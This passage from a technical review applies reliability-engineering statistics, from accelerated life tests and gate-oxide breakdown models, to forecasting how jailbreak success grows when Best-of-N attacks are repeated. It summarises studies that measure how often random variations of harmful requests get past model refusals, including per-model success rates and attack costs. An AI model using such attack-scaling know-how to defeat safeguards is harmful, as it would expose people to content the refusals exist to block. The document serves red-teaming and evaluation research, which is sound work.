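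So engineers need to know how the mechanisms combine before they can tell which way their prediction is likely to be wrong. Escobar and Meeker recommend modelling each important step separately where possible. The derivation also assumes that each mechanism's activation energy stays constant over the whole range. If a polymer softens partway through that range, the assumption fails, and the error can go in either direction.

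### The dispute over gate oxides

Engineers can also agree on which part fails but disagree about how stress makes it fail. The best-known example is the gate oxide, a thin film of silicon dioxide that insulates a transistor's control electrode. Under a constant voltage, defects build up in the film until it suddenly conducts. Engineers test it at high voltage and extrapolate to the chip's operating voltage.

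In *Metrology Development at NIST for Characterizing Wear-out and Reliability*, Suehle describes two rival models of film lifetime. In the E model, defects form through a thermodynamic process that depends on the electric field, and the logarithm of lifetime falls linearly as the field increases. In the 1/E model, holes (positive charge carriers) injected from the film's positive side cause the damage, and the logarithm of lifetime varies linearly with the reciprocal of the field. The two models predict similar lifetimes above 10 megavolts per centimetre, where engineers run most tests, but at lower fields their predictions differ by more than ten orders of magnitude.

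The next table, another original calculation, illustrates how this can happen. It also includes an inverse power law. The constants are invented, chosen so that all three curves have the same height and slope at 10 MV/cm. Each entry is the predicted lifetime divided by the lifetime at 10 MV/cm.

| Model | Lifetime formula (F is the field in MV/cm) | 11 MV/cm | 9 MV/cm | 5 MV/cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
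| E | proportional to exp(−3.5F) | 0.030 | 33 | 40 million |
| Power law | proportional to F^(−35) | 0.036 | 40 | 34 billion |
| 1/E | proportional to exp(350/F) | 0.042 | 49 | 1,600 trillion |

Between 9 and 11 MV/cm, the predictions differ by less than a factor of 1.5, a difference that ordinary variation between samples could easily hide. At 5 MV/cm, the longest predicted lifetime is about 40 million times the shortest. More data at high fields would help only if engineers could measure lifetimes precisely enough to detect the slight difference in curvature.

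Both models date from around 1985. Suehle and a colleague tried to decide between them with long tests at lower fields, published in 1997. They heated oxide films 22 nanometres thick to as much as 400°C so they would fail in a reasonable time without a very high voltage. Below about 7 MV/cm, lifetimes departed from the 1/E model, and later studies also supported the straight line of the E model. Suehle cautions that this supports the shape of the curve but not necessarily the physical explanation behind it. Heating the films also replaced part of the extrapolation in voltage with one in temperature, which is reliable only if the heat did not introduce a different mechanism.

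The results were unwelcome to chipmakers because the E model predicts shorter lifetimes. *Field Acceleration for Oxide Breakdown* (2000), from Bell Labs, calls the resulting projections very pessimistic and asks whether a more accurate version of the hole-injection theory could settle the controversy.

As manufacturers made the films thinner, the evidence changed again. Suehle's *Ultra-Thin Gate Oxide Reliability* (2002) reviewed recent evidence that damage in very thin films depends on voltage, which determines the energy of the tunneling electrons. *Is the power-law model applicable beyond the direct tunneling regime?* (2005) then compared a power law in voltage with the two older formulas, using wafer tests of up to 10,000 seconds and much longer tests on packaged devices. The long tests matched the power law and neither of the older formulas.

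That did not settle the matter for everyone. In *Reliability and Failure Processes in Thin Silicon Dioxide*, Stathis describes experiments that ran for more than a year on films thinner than 2 nanometres, under conditions as close as possible to normal operation. Over a wide enough range of stress, the time to breakdown followed no simple law. By contrast, *Current Overview of Statistical Fiber Bundles Model and Its Application* (2021) quotes the view that independent studies have "unambiguously" ruled out an exponential law in voltage for both thin and thick oxides.

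Engineers still use the E model. *Dielectric Reliability and Interface Trap Characterization in MOCVD grown In-situ Al2O3* (2024) calls it commonly used and applies it to a newer insulator, aluminium oxide, predicting a ten-year life at fields up to 1.5 MV/cm. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review, lists four models: E, 1/E, a power law in voltage, and one based on the square root of the field. When all four agree at high stress, the E model predicts the shortest life at lower stress, so it is the most cautious choice. It may be too cautious for some materials, as Croes and Tokei (2010) concluded in *E- and √E-model too conservative* for breakdown at low fields.

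No single formula has worked best for every material and thickness, but the most useful evidence has repeatedly come from long tests at low stress. In another example, *Identification of the (root E+1/E)-dependence* fitted several models to high-field data on the porous insulation between a chip's wires, then checked their predictions against low-field tests that ran for more than a year. The best predictions came from a model that combined the square root of the field with the field's reciprocal.

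Failure was also harder to detect in thinner films. In a standard test with rising voltage, Suehle found a clear jump in current when films of 5 and 10 nanometres broke down, but no detectable jump in a 3-nanometre film. Thin films often undergo a "soft" breakdown, in which the random noise in the current can grow more than 10,000-fold while the current itself rises by only 10%. A test that relies on a jump in current would miss this failure. But Stathis notes that most oxide breakdowns do not immediately stop the circuit from working, so the film may fail before the product does, and customers care about the product's lifetime.

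### How engineers check for a mechanism shift

The most direct check is to take failed units apart and find out what broke. Escobar and Meeker's guidelines require an accelerated test to produce the same failure mode that occurs in the field. If the test also produces other failure modes, engineers can analyse each mechanism separately and add the predicted rates. In the invented example with two activation energies, this would give the right total at every temperature if each mechanism had caused enough failures to fit its line.

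Taking units apart also guards against discarding data just because they don't fit. The engineers had a physical explanation for leaving out the insulation samples tested at the highest voltage. Meeker advises finding the reason for unusual observations before acting on them.

Engineers can also check for a mechanism shift by seeing whether the plotted lifetime lines for different stress levels are parallel. In one test of a new type of chip, engineers put 50 devices at each of five temperatures from 150 to 300°C to predict life at 100°C. Only devices at 250 and 300°C failed. Meeker concludes from the test that a change in slope between groups rules out a simple acceleration model. Parallel lines are weaker evidence that the mechanism is the same, because two mechanisms can produce similar spreads and a real difference may not show up in a small sample.

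Fitting a single distribution can hide a failure mechanism even in field data. Meeker describes 30 devices, of which 22 failed, 15 from surges and 7 from wear. A Weibull distribution fitted to all the failures together has a shape parameter β of 0.93. This implies that the hazard rate falls slightly with age, so someone who saw only this fit would conclude that the devices do not wear out.

Flattening in a plot of failures can also be informative. In another of Meeker's examples, engineers tested 4,156 chips for 1,370 hours. Only 28 failed, the last at 593 hours. This pattern suggests that a small defective group failed early and that the rest were sound. If so, about 0.7% of the chips would have failed by 20,000 hours, unless a new mechanism set in, whereas extending the Weibull distribution that Meeker fitted to all the chips gives about 1.2%. If the test had stopped before the plot flattened,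 engineers could not have told whether a few chips were failing early or many were failing slowly.

It takes at least three levels of stress to show whether the relation between stress and life is straight, and even then a bend can be hard to see. In the invented example, the total rate at 105°C is 6.8, about 21% below the line through 85 and 125°C. If the three groups had 5, 35 and 24 failures, as in NIST's test of heated components, the standard error of the comparison would be roughly 30%, and the bend would look like chance. Engineers would need about six times as many failures for the deviation to be twice its standard error. Yet missing this bend would lead them to overestimate life at 55°C by a factor of about 2.6.

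Keeping the extrapolation short is therefore also safer. Escobar and Meeker advise designing tests to need as little extrapolation as possible, and a later paper by Meeker and colleagues, *More Pitfalls of Accelerated Tests* (2013), lists extreme extrapolation as a pitfall.

To find unanticipated failures, Porter recommends varying all the stresses at random and applying them together. This can expose a weakness that appears only under an unusual combination of conditions, like the valves that failed at one temperature, but it does not produce a lifetime estimate. Meeker and colleagues also warn against predicting life from a highly accelerated life test, which uses severe stress to find weak points. Engineers still have to work out whether each failure could happen in normal use.

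If every unit is under high stress, none of these checks will reveal a mechanism that occurs only under mild conditions. To detect one, engineers have to keep some units at normal conditions, even though few are likely to fail. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of an electronic device that included 30 units at its operating temperature of 10°C, alongside groups at 40, 60 and 80°C. None of the 30 failed. That result would be unlikely if an unexpected mechanism destroyed half the devices within the test period, but if it destroyed 5% of them, all 30 units would survive about one time in five.

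## How success grows when the same attack is repeated

Repeating an attack changes the number of attempts but not the failure mechanism, so this should be the easiest extrapolation in security testing. The result is still badly wrong if the tester assumes that all requests are equally hard.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, a request survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Surviving means that the model refuses every time. When p is 2%, the chance of survival is 13% for 100 attempts and about two in a billion for 1,000. The hazard rate, which is the chance that the next attempt succeeds when all earlier ones have failed, is constant, so it is still 2% after 500 refusals.

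Now suppose that p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 20% for half the requests in a test and 0.2% for the other half. After 20 attempts on each request, the attack has yet to succeed on 49% of them, compared with 12% if every request had the average p of 10.1%. The difference arises because the attack has succeeded on nearly all the easy requests by then, while nearly all the hard ones remain. The average chance of success on the next attempt at a remaining request is 0.4%, down from 10.1% on the first attempt, although neither the model nor the attack has changed.

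When requests differ in p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, all N attempts fail on more requests than the average p would predict. This is always true for N above 1, because (1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, so its average over unequal requests is higher than its value at the average p.

### A worked example

Real requests vary more smoothly than this. The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe them. It covers quantities between 0 and 1, and its density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). Its mean is α/(α + β). When α is below 1, the density rises steeply as p approaches 0, so many requests are very hard.

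The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4. The average p is then 9.1%, but half the requests have a p below about 4%, and 12% have a p below one in a thousand. For a Beta distribution, the share of requests that survive N attempts is exactly

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The chance that the next attempt succeeds on a request that has survived N attempts is α/(α + β + N).

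| Attempts per request (N) | ASR@N | ASR@N if every request had p = 9.1% | Chance that the next attempt succeeds on a surviving request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 99.99% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.99% | 0.04% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | over 99.99% | 0.004% |

If every request had the average odds of success, an attacker with 100 attempts would almost certainly succeed on any given request. When the odds vary between requests, the attacker still fails on more than a quarter of requests after 100 attempts and about a tenth after 1,000. Each further tenfold increase in attempts cuts that share to about 40% of its previous value.

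### The same effect in aircraft parts

Reliability engineers observed this effect long before language models existed. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate* (1963, reprinted in *Technometrics* in 2000), Frank Proschan studied the air conditioning systems of a fleet of jet airplanes. When he pooled the times between failures from all the planes, the hazard rate appeared to fall, as if a system became less likely to fail the longer it had run. Each plane's hazard rate was constant, but the rates differed between planes, and the long failure-free periods came mostly from the planes with lower rates.

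Lindqvist (2006), in *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems*, reports a later analysis of the same data that supports this explanation. The estimated variance of the planes' failure rates was about 0.11 on a scale where the average rate is 1, so a typical plane differed from the average by about a third. The analysis also found that failures tended to become slightly more frequent as the planes accumulated operating time. An engineer relying on the pooled curve alone would have concluded that the systems improved with use, when if anything they were getting worse.

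The result holds however the rates are distributed. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (2026), a paper on insurance mathematics, proves that if units whose hazard rates never rise are mixed in any proportions, the mixture's hazard rate never rises either. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) notes that with two groups, each with a constant rate, the pooled rate falls towards the lower of the two.

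The same mathematics applies here as for competing failure mechanisms, since the logarithm of a sum of exponentials is convex. In this case, each exponential is the survival curve of one request. A tester who fits a constant hazard rate to the first few attempts and extrapolates from it will therefore predict too many successes.

Littlewood and colleagues left open whether an attacker's hazard rate rises or falls with effort. Differences in difficulty between targets also complicate this question, because they would make the rate fall even for an attacker who only repeated one attack.

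### Best-of-N sampling and its power law

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeating a simple attack raises its success rate. Best-of-N sampling submits random variations of a request until one succeeds or N attempts have been made. It needs only query access and doesn't use refusals to guide later attempts. They tested 159 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, with up to 10,000 attempts per request for text and 7,200 for images and speech. A language model judged the answers, and people reviewed all those it flagged as successes.

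A single unaltered request succeeded 0.6% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model. The attack success rate rose to 41% at 100 attempts and 78% at 10,000. At 10,000 attempts, the rate was 89% for GPT-4o and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A run of 100 attempts per request on GPT-4o cost only $9.

The attack depends on randomness in both the input and the output. When Hughes and colleagues resubmitted a successful input unchanged, it worked again only about 20% of the time. When they made 500 attempts at each original request without varying it, far fewer requests succeeded than with random variations, which raised the ASR by a factor of 3.5 to 22 on three leading models. Repetition hardly helped when they also switched off the models' own randomness. The attempts are then nearly identical, so the formula for independent attempts does not apply.

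Hughes and colleagues found that the ASR closely followed

−log(ASR@N) = a × N^(−b),

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law, which appears as a straight line when both −log(ASR) and N are on logarithmic scales. When the ASR is high, −log(ASR) nearly equals the share of requests that have survived. At an ASR of 90%, for example, it is 0.105, and the surviving share is 0.10. The slope b was similar for many of the models, but a varied a good deal.

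They then tested the curve's forecasts by fitting it to the results for up to 1,000 attempts and extending it to the final budget, which was 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and speech. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for speech, or about 4.6 overall. An error of that size is large if the ASR has little room left to grow. In the worked example above, the ASR rises by only 6.4 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, so an error of 4.6 points would be most of the change.

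The forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR, which made those models look safer than they are. For some models, including GPT-4o, the measured curve bent slightly away from the straight line because the ASR grew faster than the power law predicted.

The curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 departed in the other direction, flattening at large N, because of how the experiment stopped. The attack on a request ended as soon as the automated judge flagged a success. If a person later overruled the judge, the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left. A reliability engineer would have treated it as a censored observation. The flattening therefore does not show that some requests would never succeed.

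### Where the power law comes from

The power law is puzzling because each request's chance of survival should fall exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained it by how p is distributed over the requests. They first plotted each request separately, using Hughes's data and similar data on mathematical problems, and found the expected exponential curves. This is weak evidence that the attempts are independent if the curves were calculated from each request's total number of successes, as in the standard method, because that calculation produces a nearly exponential curve regardless of the order of the successes. A stronger reason to think the attempts are independent is that the attack ignores earlier answers.

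They then proved a theorem about the average. Suppose that for small p the density of single-attempt success probabilities is approximately C × p^(b−1), for some positive constants C and b. Then for large N,

−log(ASR@N) ≈ C × Γ(b) × N^(−b).

For small p, (1 − p)^N is close to exp(−Np), so the requests for which all N attempts fail are mainly those with p below about 1/N. Under the assumed density, the share of requests with p below 1/N is proportional to N^(−b). The share for which all N attempts fail scales the same way, and integrating exp(−Np) × C × p^(b−1) over p gives its exact constant, C × Γ(b).

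Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the converse holds. If the average follows a power law with exponent b at large N, the density near zero must have this form. The slope of the curve therefore measures how common very hard requests are. When b is small, they are common and the ASR climbs slowly. If p is spread evenly from zero upwards, b is 1, and ten times as many attempts cut the surviving share to a tenth. For the Beta distribution, b equals α, so the surviving share in the worked example is about 1.69 × N^(−0.4) at large N, and halving it takes 5.7 times as many attempts.

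If no request has a p below some minimum, survival eventually falls exponentially instead of following a power law. This explains an exception in Hughes's data, where the ASR for Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues found that every request to that model had succeeded within the budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average down. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of the other models for which the forecasts were too low.

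The theorem doesn't explain why the requests have such a distribution. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that people who build test sets deliberately include a range of difficulties, and that researchers pay more attention to data that follow a neat law. If so, b depends on the choice of requests as much as on the model, and a tester can't apply the same value to a different set. The law also may not hold at budgets beyond those tested, since every finite set has a hardest request.

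### Forecasting from 100 attempts

A tester could calculate ASR@N for any N from the distribution of p, but has only a few attempts per request from which to estimate that distribution. The obvious method estimates each request's p as its share of successful attempts, puts these estimates into 1 − (1 − p)^N, and averages the results. This fails on the requests that matter most, because a request with no successes in 100 attempts gets an estimated p of zero, and the method then predicts that no number of attempts will succeed.

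In the worked example, all 100 attempts fail for 26.4% of requests. Treating them all as unbreakable, as the obvious method does, gives a forecast ASR@1000 of about 74%, but the true figure is 89%.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, by Feng, Liu and colleagues, avoids this by fitting a Beta distribution to all the requests together. The method has three steps:

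1. Try each request n times and count its successes, k.
2. Use maximum likelihood, as in a life test, to find α and β from these counts. For given α and β, the probability of k successes in n attempts is proportional to B(k + α, n − k + β)/B(α, β), where B(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y).
3. Extend the measured result with the fitted α: ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

In the second step, a request with no successes counts as a survivor, so nobody has to assign it a value of p.

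The third step starts from the measured ASR@n, so it does not need β. In the worked example, it gives 1 − 0.264 × (100/1,000)^0.4, or 89.5%; the exact value is 89.4%. Feng and colleagues also describe a version that uses both fitted constants and no measured starting point. It worked better when some requests had received many more attempts than others and the forecast extrapolated only a short way.

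They tested the method on 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. One attack made random changes to the text, and the other two used language models trained to write jailbreaks. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts on each of 159 requests to measure the true ASR@1000, then forecast it using only 100 randomly chosen attempts per request. The average error was 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

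Some of these forecasts were easy because the ASR was already close to 100%. For the six combinations with a true ASR@1000 below 95%, the average errors were 2.5 and 17.3 points. The largest error was 6 points, for a forecast of 82.5% when the true figure was 88.6%. Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low and two were too high. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this underestimation but do not explain it.

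The Beta distribution is a convenient assumption that did not always hold. It passed statistical checks for nine combinations, was borderline for one and failed for two. The poor fits tended to have too many requests with a p near 0 or 1. The forecasts for those combinations were still reasonably accurate, perhaps because a tenfold extrapolation depends on only part of the distribution.

### How precise such a forecast can be

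Both the number of requests and the number of attempts limit the forecast's precision. For the 159 requests in the worked example, the standard variance formula would give α a standard error of about 0.036 even if the tester knew every request's p exactly. The 95% interval for α would then run from about 0.33 to 0.47.

With an ASR@100 of 73.6%, that interval gives forecasts of 88% to 91% for ASR@1000, which is precise enough for most purposes. But a developer who wants to know how many attempts an attacker needs to reach an ASR of 95% gets a much wider range from the same interval, about 3,400 to 15,000. The surviving share changes slowly with N, so a small error in the ASR corresponds to a large error in the number of attempts. The calculation leaves out the sampling error in ASR@100 itself, which would widen both ranges.

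Feng and colleagues found in simulations that adding requests often helps more than adding attempts per request. With 10,000 attempts to spend and the same Beta distribution as in the worked example, they estimated α most precisely by trying about 1,000 requests ten times each. Most public test sets have far fewer requests. A tester with only 159 can only make more attempts on each.

### Spending attempts on the hardest requests

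Testers can spread attempts unevenly across requests. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) also fits a Beta distribution by maximum likelihood, but uses what it calls dynamic sampling. Each new attempt goes to the request with the fewest successes so far, with ties broken by fewest attempts. Every request therefore gets one attempt at the start, and a request that succeeds gets no more until all the others have succeeded too, so most attempts go to the hardest requests. Dynamic sampling does not make the attack adaptive, because it changes only which request the tester tries next.

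Whether a request succeeds on 25% or 75% of attempts makes almost no difference to ASR@1000, because at least one of 1,000 attempts will almost certainly succeed. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues show that the ideal number of attempts to spend on a request is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2N−1), where p is the request's success rate per attempt and N is the number of attempts in the forecast. This is largest when p equals 1/(2N). The most informative requests for forecasting ASR@1000 are those that succeed about once in 2,000 attempts, since much easier requests are almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts and much harder ones will probably fail every time.

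Choosing requests by their results doesn't bias the likelihood calculation, because the choice depends only on outcomes already in the data, but it would distort methods that need the same number of attempts on every request.

In one simulation, Kazdan and colleagues spread p evenly between 0 and 1 over 64 problems and forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts from a total of only 256 attempts. Their Beta fit had a typical error of about 0.4 percentage points when they divided the attempts evenly among the problems and 0.2 points with dynamic sampling. An earlier method by Schaeffer and colleagues, which sorts the estimated probabilities into bins, was off by about 17 points with even sampling and 5 with dynamic sampling. The fitting method mattered far more than how the attempts were allocated. But an even spread of p is a Beta distribution with α and β both equal to 1, so the simulation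 favoured the Beta fit.

Dynamic sampling helps most when a few requests are hard and many are easy. When most requests are hard, few of them drop out, so the attempts are spread almost evenly. A tester facing a very robust model would therefore gain little from dynamic sampling. On real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not separate its benefit from the benefit of better fitting.

They also criticise fitting a straight line to the measured curve. Ordinary regression assumes that the points have independent errors and are equally certain, but these points all come from the same attempts, and some are much less certain than others. More seriously, the early part of the curve may follow a different law from the later part. If most requests are moderately hard and a few are extremely hard, the moderately hard ones determine the slope at small N and the extremely hard ones determine it at large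 N. A line fitted to the early part will then predict too much success.

In Kazdan and colleagues' comparisons on real data, regression did badly and sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. This is not direct evidence against Hughes's forecasts, because their regression formula makes the success rate itself a power of N, which can grow without limit, while Hughes's formula cannot exceed 100%.

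All these estimators assume that p stays fixed for each request. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that learn from the model's earlier responses.

### Attacks that change places

The ASR at one attempt depends only on the average p, so two attacks can rank one way at N = 1 and the other way at N = 100. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack written by a specially trained language model did better than random text changes on a single attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. The table gives the success rates implied by the Beta distributions they fitted to the two attacks, and the measured rates at 1,000 attempts.

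| Attempts per request | Trained attack model (α = 0.16, β = 0.44) | Random text changes (α = 0.37, β = 2.14) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 10 | 49% | 50% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 75% | 93% |

The trained attack works well on some requests and hardly at all on others. Random changes seldom work on any given attempt, but they leave fewer requests with almost no chance of success. The attack with the larger α gains more from repetition. Feng and colleagues describe a small α as a sign of fast growth in one passage, but their own formula and results contradict this.

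The fitted curves cross at about 9 attempts, slightly earlier than the measured ones, so the Beta distribution predicts the reversal but not its exact position. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports another pair of attacks whose order reversed when the number and arrangement of attempts changed.

The same can happen with two target models. The model that refuses more often on the first attempt may have the higher ASR after 1,000 attempts if its weaknesses are spread over all the requests and the other model's are concentrated in a few. A tester who can make only a few attempts should therefore estimate α for each model or attack before ranking them for an attacker who can make many more.

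The choice of judge can affect α as well as the overall success rate. For random text changes against Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and colleagues estimated α at 0.81 with one judge and 0.54 with another. The measured ASR@1000 was 97.6% with the first judge and 88.0% with the second. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, repeating requests unchanged succeeded on 100% of them when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, 50% when a language model scored the answers, and about 42% when people reviewed them informally. Some of the apparent growth with N may come from a lenient judge accepting incoherent answers, which a good curve fit would not reveal.

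## Whether the fitted curve holds at larger budgets

A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 usually assumes that the curve keeps its slope. Yet most forecasts by Feng and colleagues were too low, as were some by Hughes and colleagues. Two papers from 2026 describe ways attack success can grow faster than a power law. They differ on whether the cause is the model under attack or the test set.

### An exponential factor under strong attack

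Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, sampled answers repeatedly to plain requests and to requests with extra text that an automated search had found. They call the extra text a prompt injection, although that term more often refers to instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Without the extra text, the share of requests that survived N attempts fell as a power law. With it, the share could fall much faster, following

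1 − ASR@N ≈ C × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN),

where C, ν and μ are constants. The first two factors are the familiar power law, with ν in place of b. The last factor is new, and it disappears if μ is zero.

Halder and colleagues trace the difference to the safest requests. Suppose every request has a single-attempt success probability of at least p_min, and the share of requests within a small distance of that minimum is proportional to the distance raised to the power ν. They prove that the formula then holds for large N, with μ = −ln(1 − p_min), which is close to p_min when p_min is small. If some requests have success probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and the result reduces to the power law that Schaeffer and colleagues derived. On this account, a strong attack changes the shape of the curve because it leaves no request almost perfectly safe.

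A short test would not reveal a small minimum. Suppose ν is 0.4 and p_min is 0.1%. Between 10 and 100 attempts, the exponential factor falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, so a tester would measure a slope of about 0.44 instead of 0.40. If 26.4% of requests survive 100 attempts, as in the earlier worked example, a power law with a slope of 0.4 predicts that 10.5% will survive 1,000 attempts and 4.2% 10,000 attempts. Including the exponential factor lowers these predictions to 4.3% and 0.0002%.

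Under attack, the curve for Llama 3.2 3B departed substantially from a power law, but the curve for a stronger model that Halder and colleagues call "GPT-Turbo-4.5" stayed close to one. They suggest that the power law persists in stronger models because the same attack is weak relative to those models' safety training. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* reports broadly consistent behaviour in models from 3 to 70 billion parameters, with two search methods and two sets of requests.

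Halder and colleagues also derive both curves from a simplified model of text generation, adapted from the physics of disordered magnets. In this model, added text acts like a magnetic field that pulls the output towards unsafe answers. Short text acts as a weak field and gives a power law, while long text acts as a strong one and gives the exponential factor. This shows that one mechanism could produce both curves, but the derivation assumes a language with only two possible tokens.

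### A model with no fixed exponent

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both the power law and the meaning of the exponential factor. Biroli's alternative comes from the physics of glasses, and treats a jailbreak as the crossing of a barrier between safe and unsafe answers. The chance that one answer is unsafe is

p = exp(−A − B/T),

with a maximum of 1. T is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. A is a fixed barrier that belongs to the request. B is a second barrier that belongs to the particular random variation of the request, so each new variation draws a new value. The term B/T has the same form as E/kT in the Arrhenius relationship, and a higher temperature makes this barrier easier to cross. Temperature has no effect on A.

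Five numbers describe a model under a given attack. The first two are the mean and spread of A, which follows a bell curve across requests. For each request, B follows an exponential distribution with its own rate. The logarithm of that rate also follows a bell curve across requests, and its mean and spread are the third and fourth numbers. The fifth is the correlation between A and the logarithm of the rate.

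When every attempt uses a new variation, a request affects ASR@N only through its average p. In Biroli's model, these averages are approximately lognormal across requests. Near zero, a lognormal density falls faster than any power of p, so extremely hard requests are rarer than under the Beta distribution. The slope therefore keeps rising, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of N.

Biroli measured this rise on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. By one judge's labels, the slope was 0.33 at 30 attempts, 0.49 at 100, 0.74 at 1,000 and 0.89 at 3,000. Ten times as many attempts would leave 32% of the surviving requests unbroken at a slope of 0.49, and 13% at 0.89. A tester who extrapolated from the early slope would predict too few successes, which may explain many of the low forecasts by Hughes, Feng and their colleagues.

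There is also some evidence for the barriers. In a smaller Qwen2.5 model, with 3 billion parameters, Biroli could partly predict how well a variation would work from the model's internal state before it had written any answer. The variations consisted of random noise. When Biroli shifted the noise by one standard deviation in the direction that should lower the barrier, the success rate rose from 5.6% to 16.4%. An equal shift the other way reduced it to 2.2%, and shifts in a random direction made almost no difference. This supports the idea that each variation sets its own barrier. But the experiment gives no evidence about how the barriers differ between requests, which a forecast of ASR@N depends on.

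### The forecast to 10,000 attempts

To test the forecasts, Biroli attacked both Qwen models with 400 harmful requests from the public AdvBench dataset. The first run used 100 variations of each request and drew 300 answers to each. The second used 10,000 new variations of each request, with one answer to each. Biroli fitted the five numbers to the first run and used them to predict the share of requests for which every attack would fail in the second.

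Beyond 100 attempts, the barrier model's predictions of the surviving share were typically wrong by a factor of 1.2 for both the smaller and the larger model (an average error of 0.09 in the base-10 logarithm). The Beta distribution, also fitted to the first run, was typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 for the smaller model and 1.9 for the larger one (average errors of 0.22 and 0.29).

For the smaller model, this advantage has little practical value. The two forecasts were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and their accuracy differed only once the ASR was above 99.9%. For the larger model, their accuracy differed within a few hundred attempts, when many more requests had not yet succeeded.

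The "100 attempts" in the first run were 100 variations with 300 answers each, so Biroli had 30,000 answers per request, three times as many as in the run that the model had to predict. This is a reasonable way to compare two curves, but it does not show that a tester could make the same forecast from 100 single answers, as Feng and colleagues did.

Biroli also fitted the model to a random half of the requests, and it predicted the survival of the other half fairly well. Under stricter labelling, its average errors were between 0.02 and 0.07, compared with 0.11 to 0.21 for the Beta distribution. With the more lenient judge and the smaller model, the error was 0.46, or a factor of nearly three, because one or two requests determined the end of each half's curve. On 200 HarmBench requests labelled by the lenient judge, the error was 0.11, compared with 0.19 for the Beta distribution and 0.78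 for a power law.

All five models were open, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only the two Qwen models went through the 10,000-attempt test. Most of the experiments used AdvBench. The attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the text inside the model, which requires access to the weights. Randomly changing the characters doesn't require that access, and it produced curves of the same form but with different constants. Biroli excludes attacks that search step by step for a better input.

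The constants also changed with the noise strength. When Biroli doubled it, the typical single-attempt success rate on the smaller Qwen model rose from 0.1% to 4.5%, and the average barrier fell by more than half. Even stronger noise did not help, because it destroyed too much of the request. A fit to a weak attack therefore does not give the curve for a stronger one.

### Predicting another temperature

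Biroli's model can also predict success at one sampling temperature from tests at another. If p(1) is the chance of success at a temperature of 1, then at temperature T it is

p(T) = e^(−A(1 − 1/T)) × p(1)^(1/T).

For a request with A = 1.81, the average for the smaller Qwen model, and a 5% chance of success at temperature 1, the formula gives 1.5% at temperature 0.5 and 7.4% at temperature 1.5. A pure Arrhenius law, where temperature acts on the whole barrier, would give 0.25% and 13.6%. The pure law exaggerates the effect in both directions because it makes the fixed barrier A vary with temperature.

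Biroli checked the formula on 100 requests to the smaller model at temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5, using constants fitted at temperature 1. The formula's errors were 3.7 to 7.5 times smaller than those of the pure law.

In principle, a tester could raise the sampling temperature to collect more successes, much as an engineer uses heat in an accelerated life test. In this example, though, going from a temperature of 1 to 1.5 yields only about 1.5 times as many successes. The tester would also need to know A, just as the engineer needs to know the activation energy.

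### The hardest request in a finite test set

Biroli's explanation for the exponential factor is that test sets are finite. In a set of R requests, one must have the lowest single-attempt success probability, p_min. Once the attack has succeeded on nearly all the others, the surviving share is approximately

(1 − p_min)^N / R,

which is a pure exponential. The change comes at around 1/p_min attempts, when even the hardest request has probably given way.

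The change comes later with more requests, because a larger set is likely to contain a harder one. With the values Biroli fitted to the larger Qwen model, the hardest request has a p of about 1 in 2,600 in a set of 40, about 1 in 11,000 in a set of 400, and about 1 in 37,000 in a set of 4,000. Biroli found the same pattern in the data by drawing random subsets of the 400 requests. Each subset's curve followed the general one until its hardest request determined its shape, which happened later in larger subsets.

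This exponential is mathematically the same as Halder and colleagues', but Biroli disagrees with them about what p_min represents. Halder and colleagues treat it as a property of the model under attack, so μ should settle at a positive value as the test set grows. If Biroli is right, μ should keep falling towards zero as testers add harder requests.

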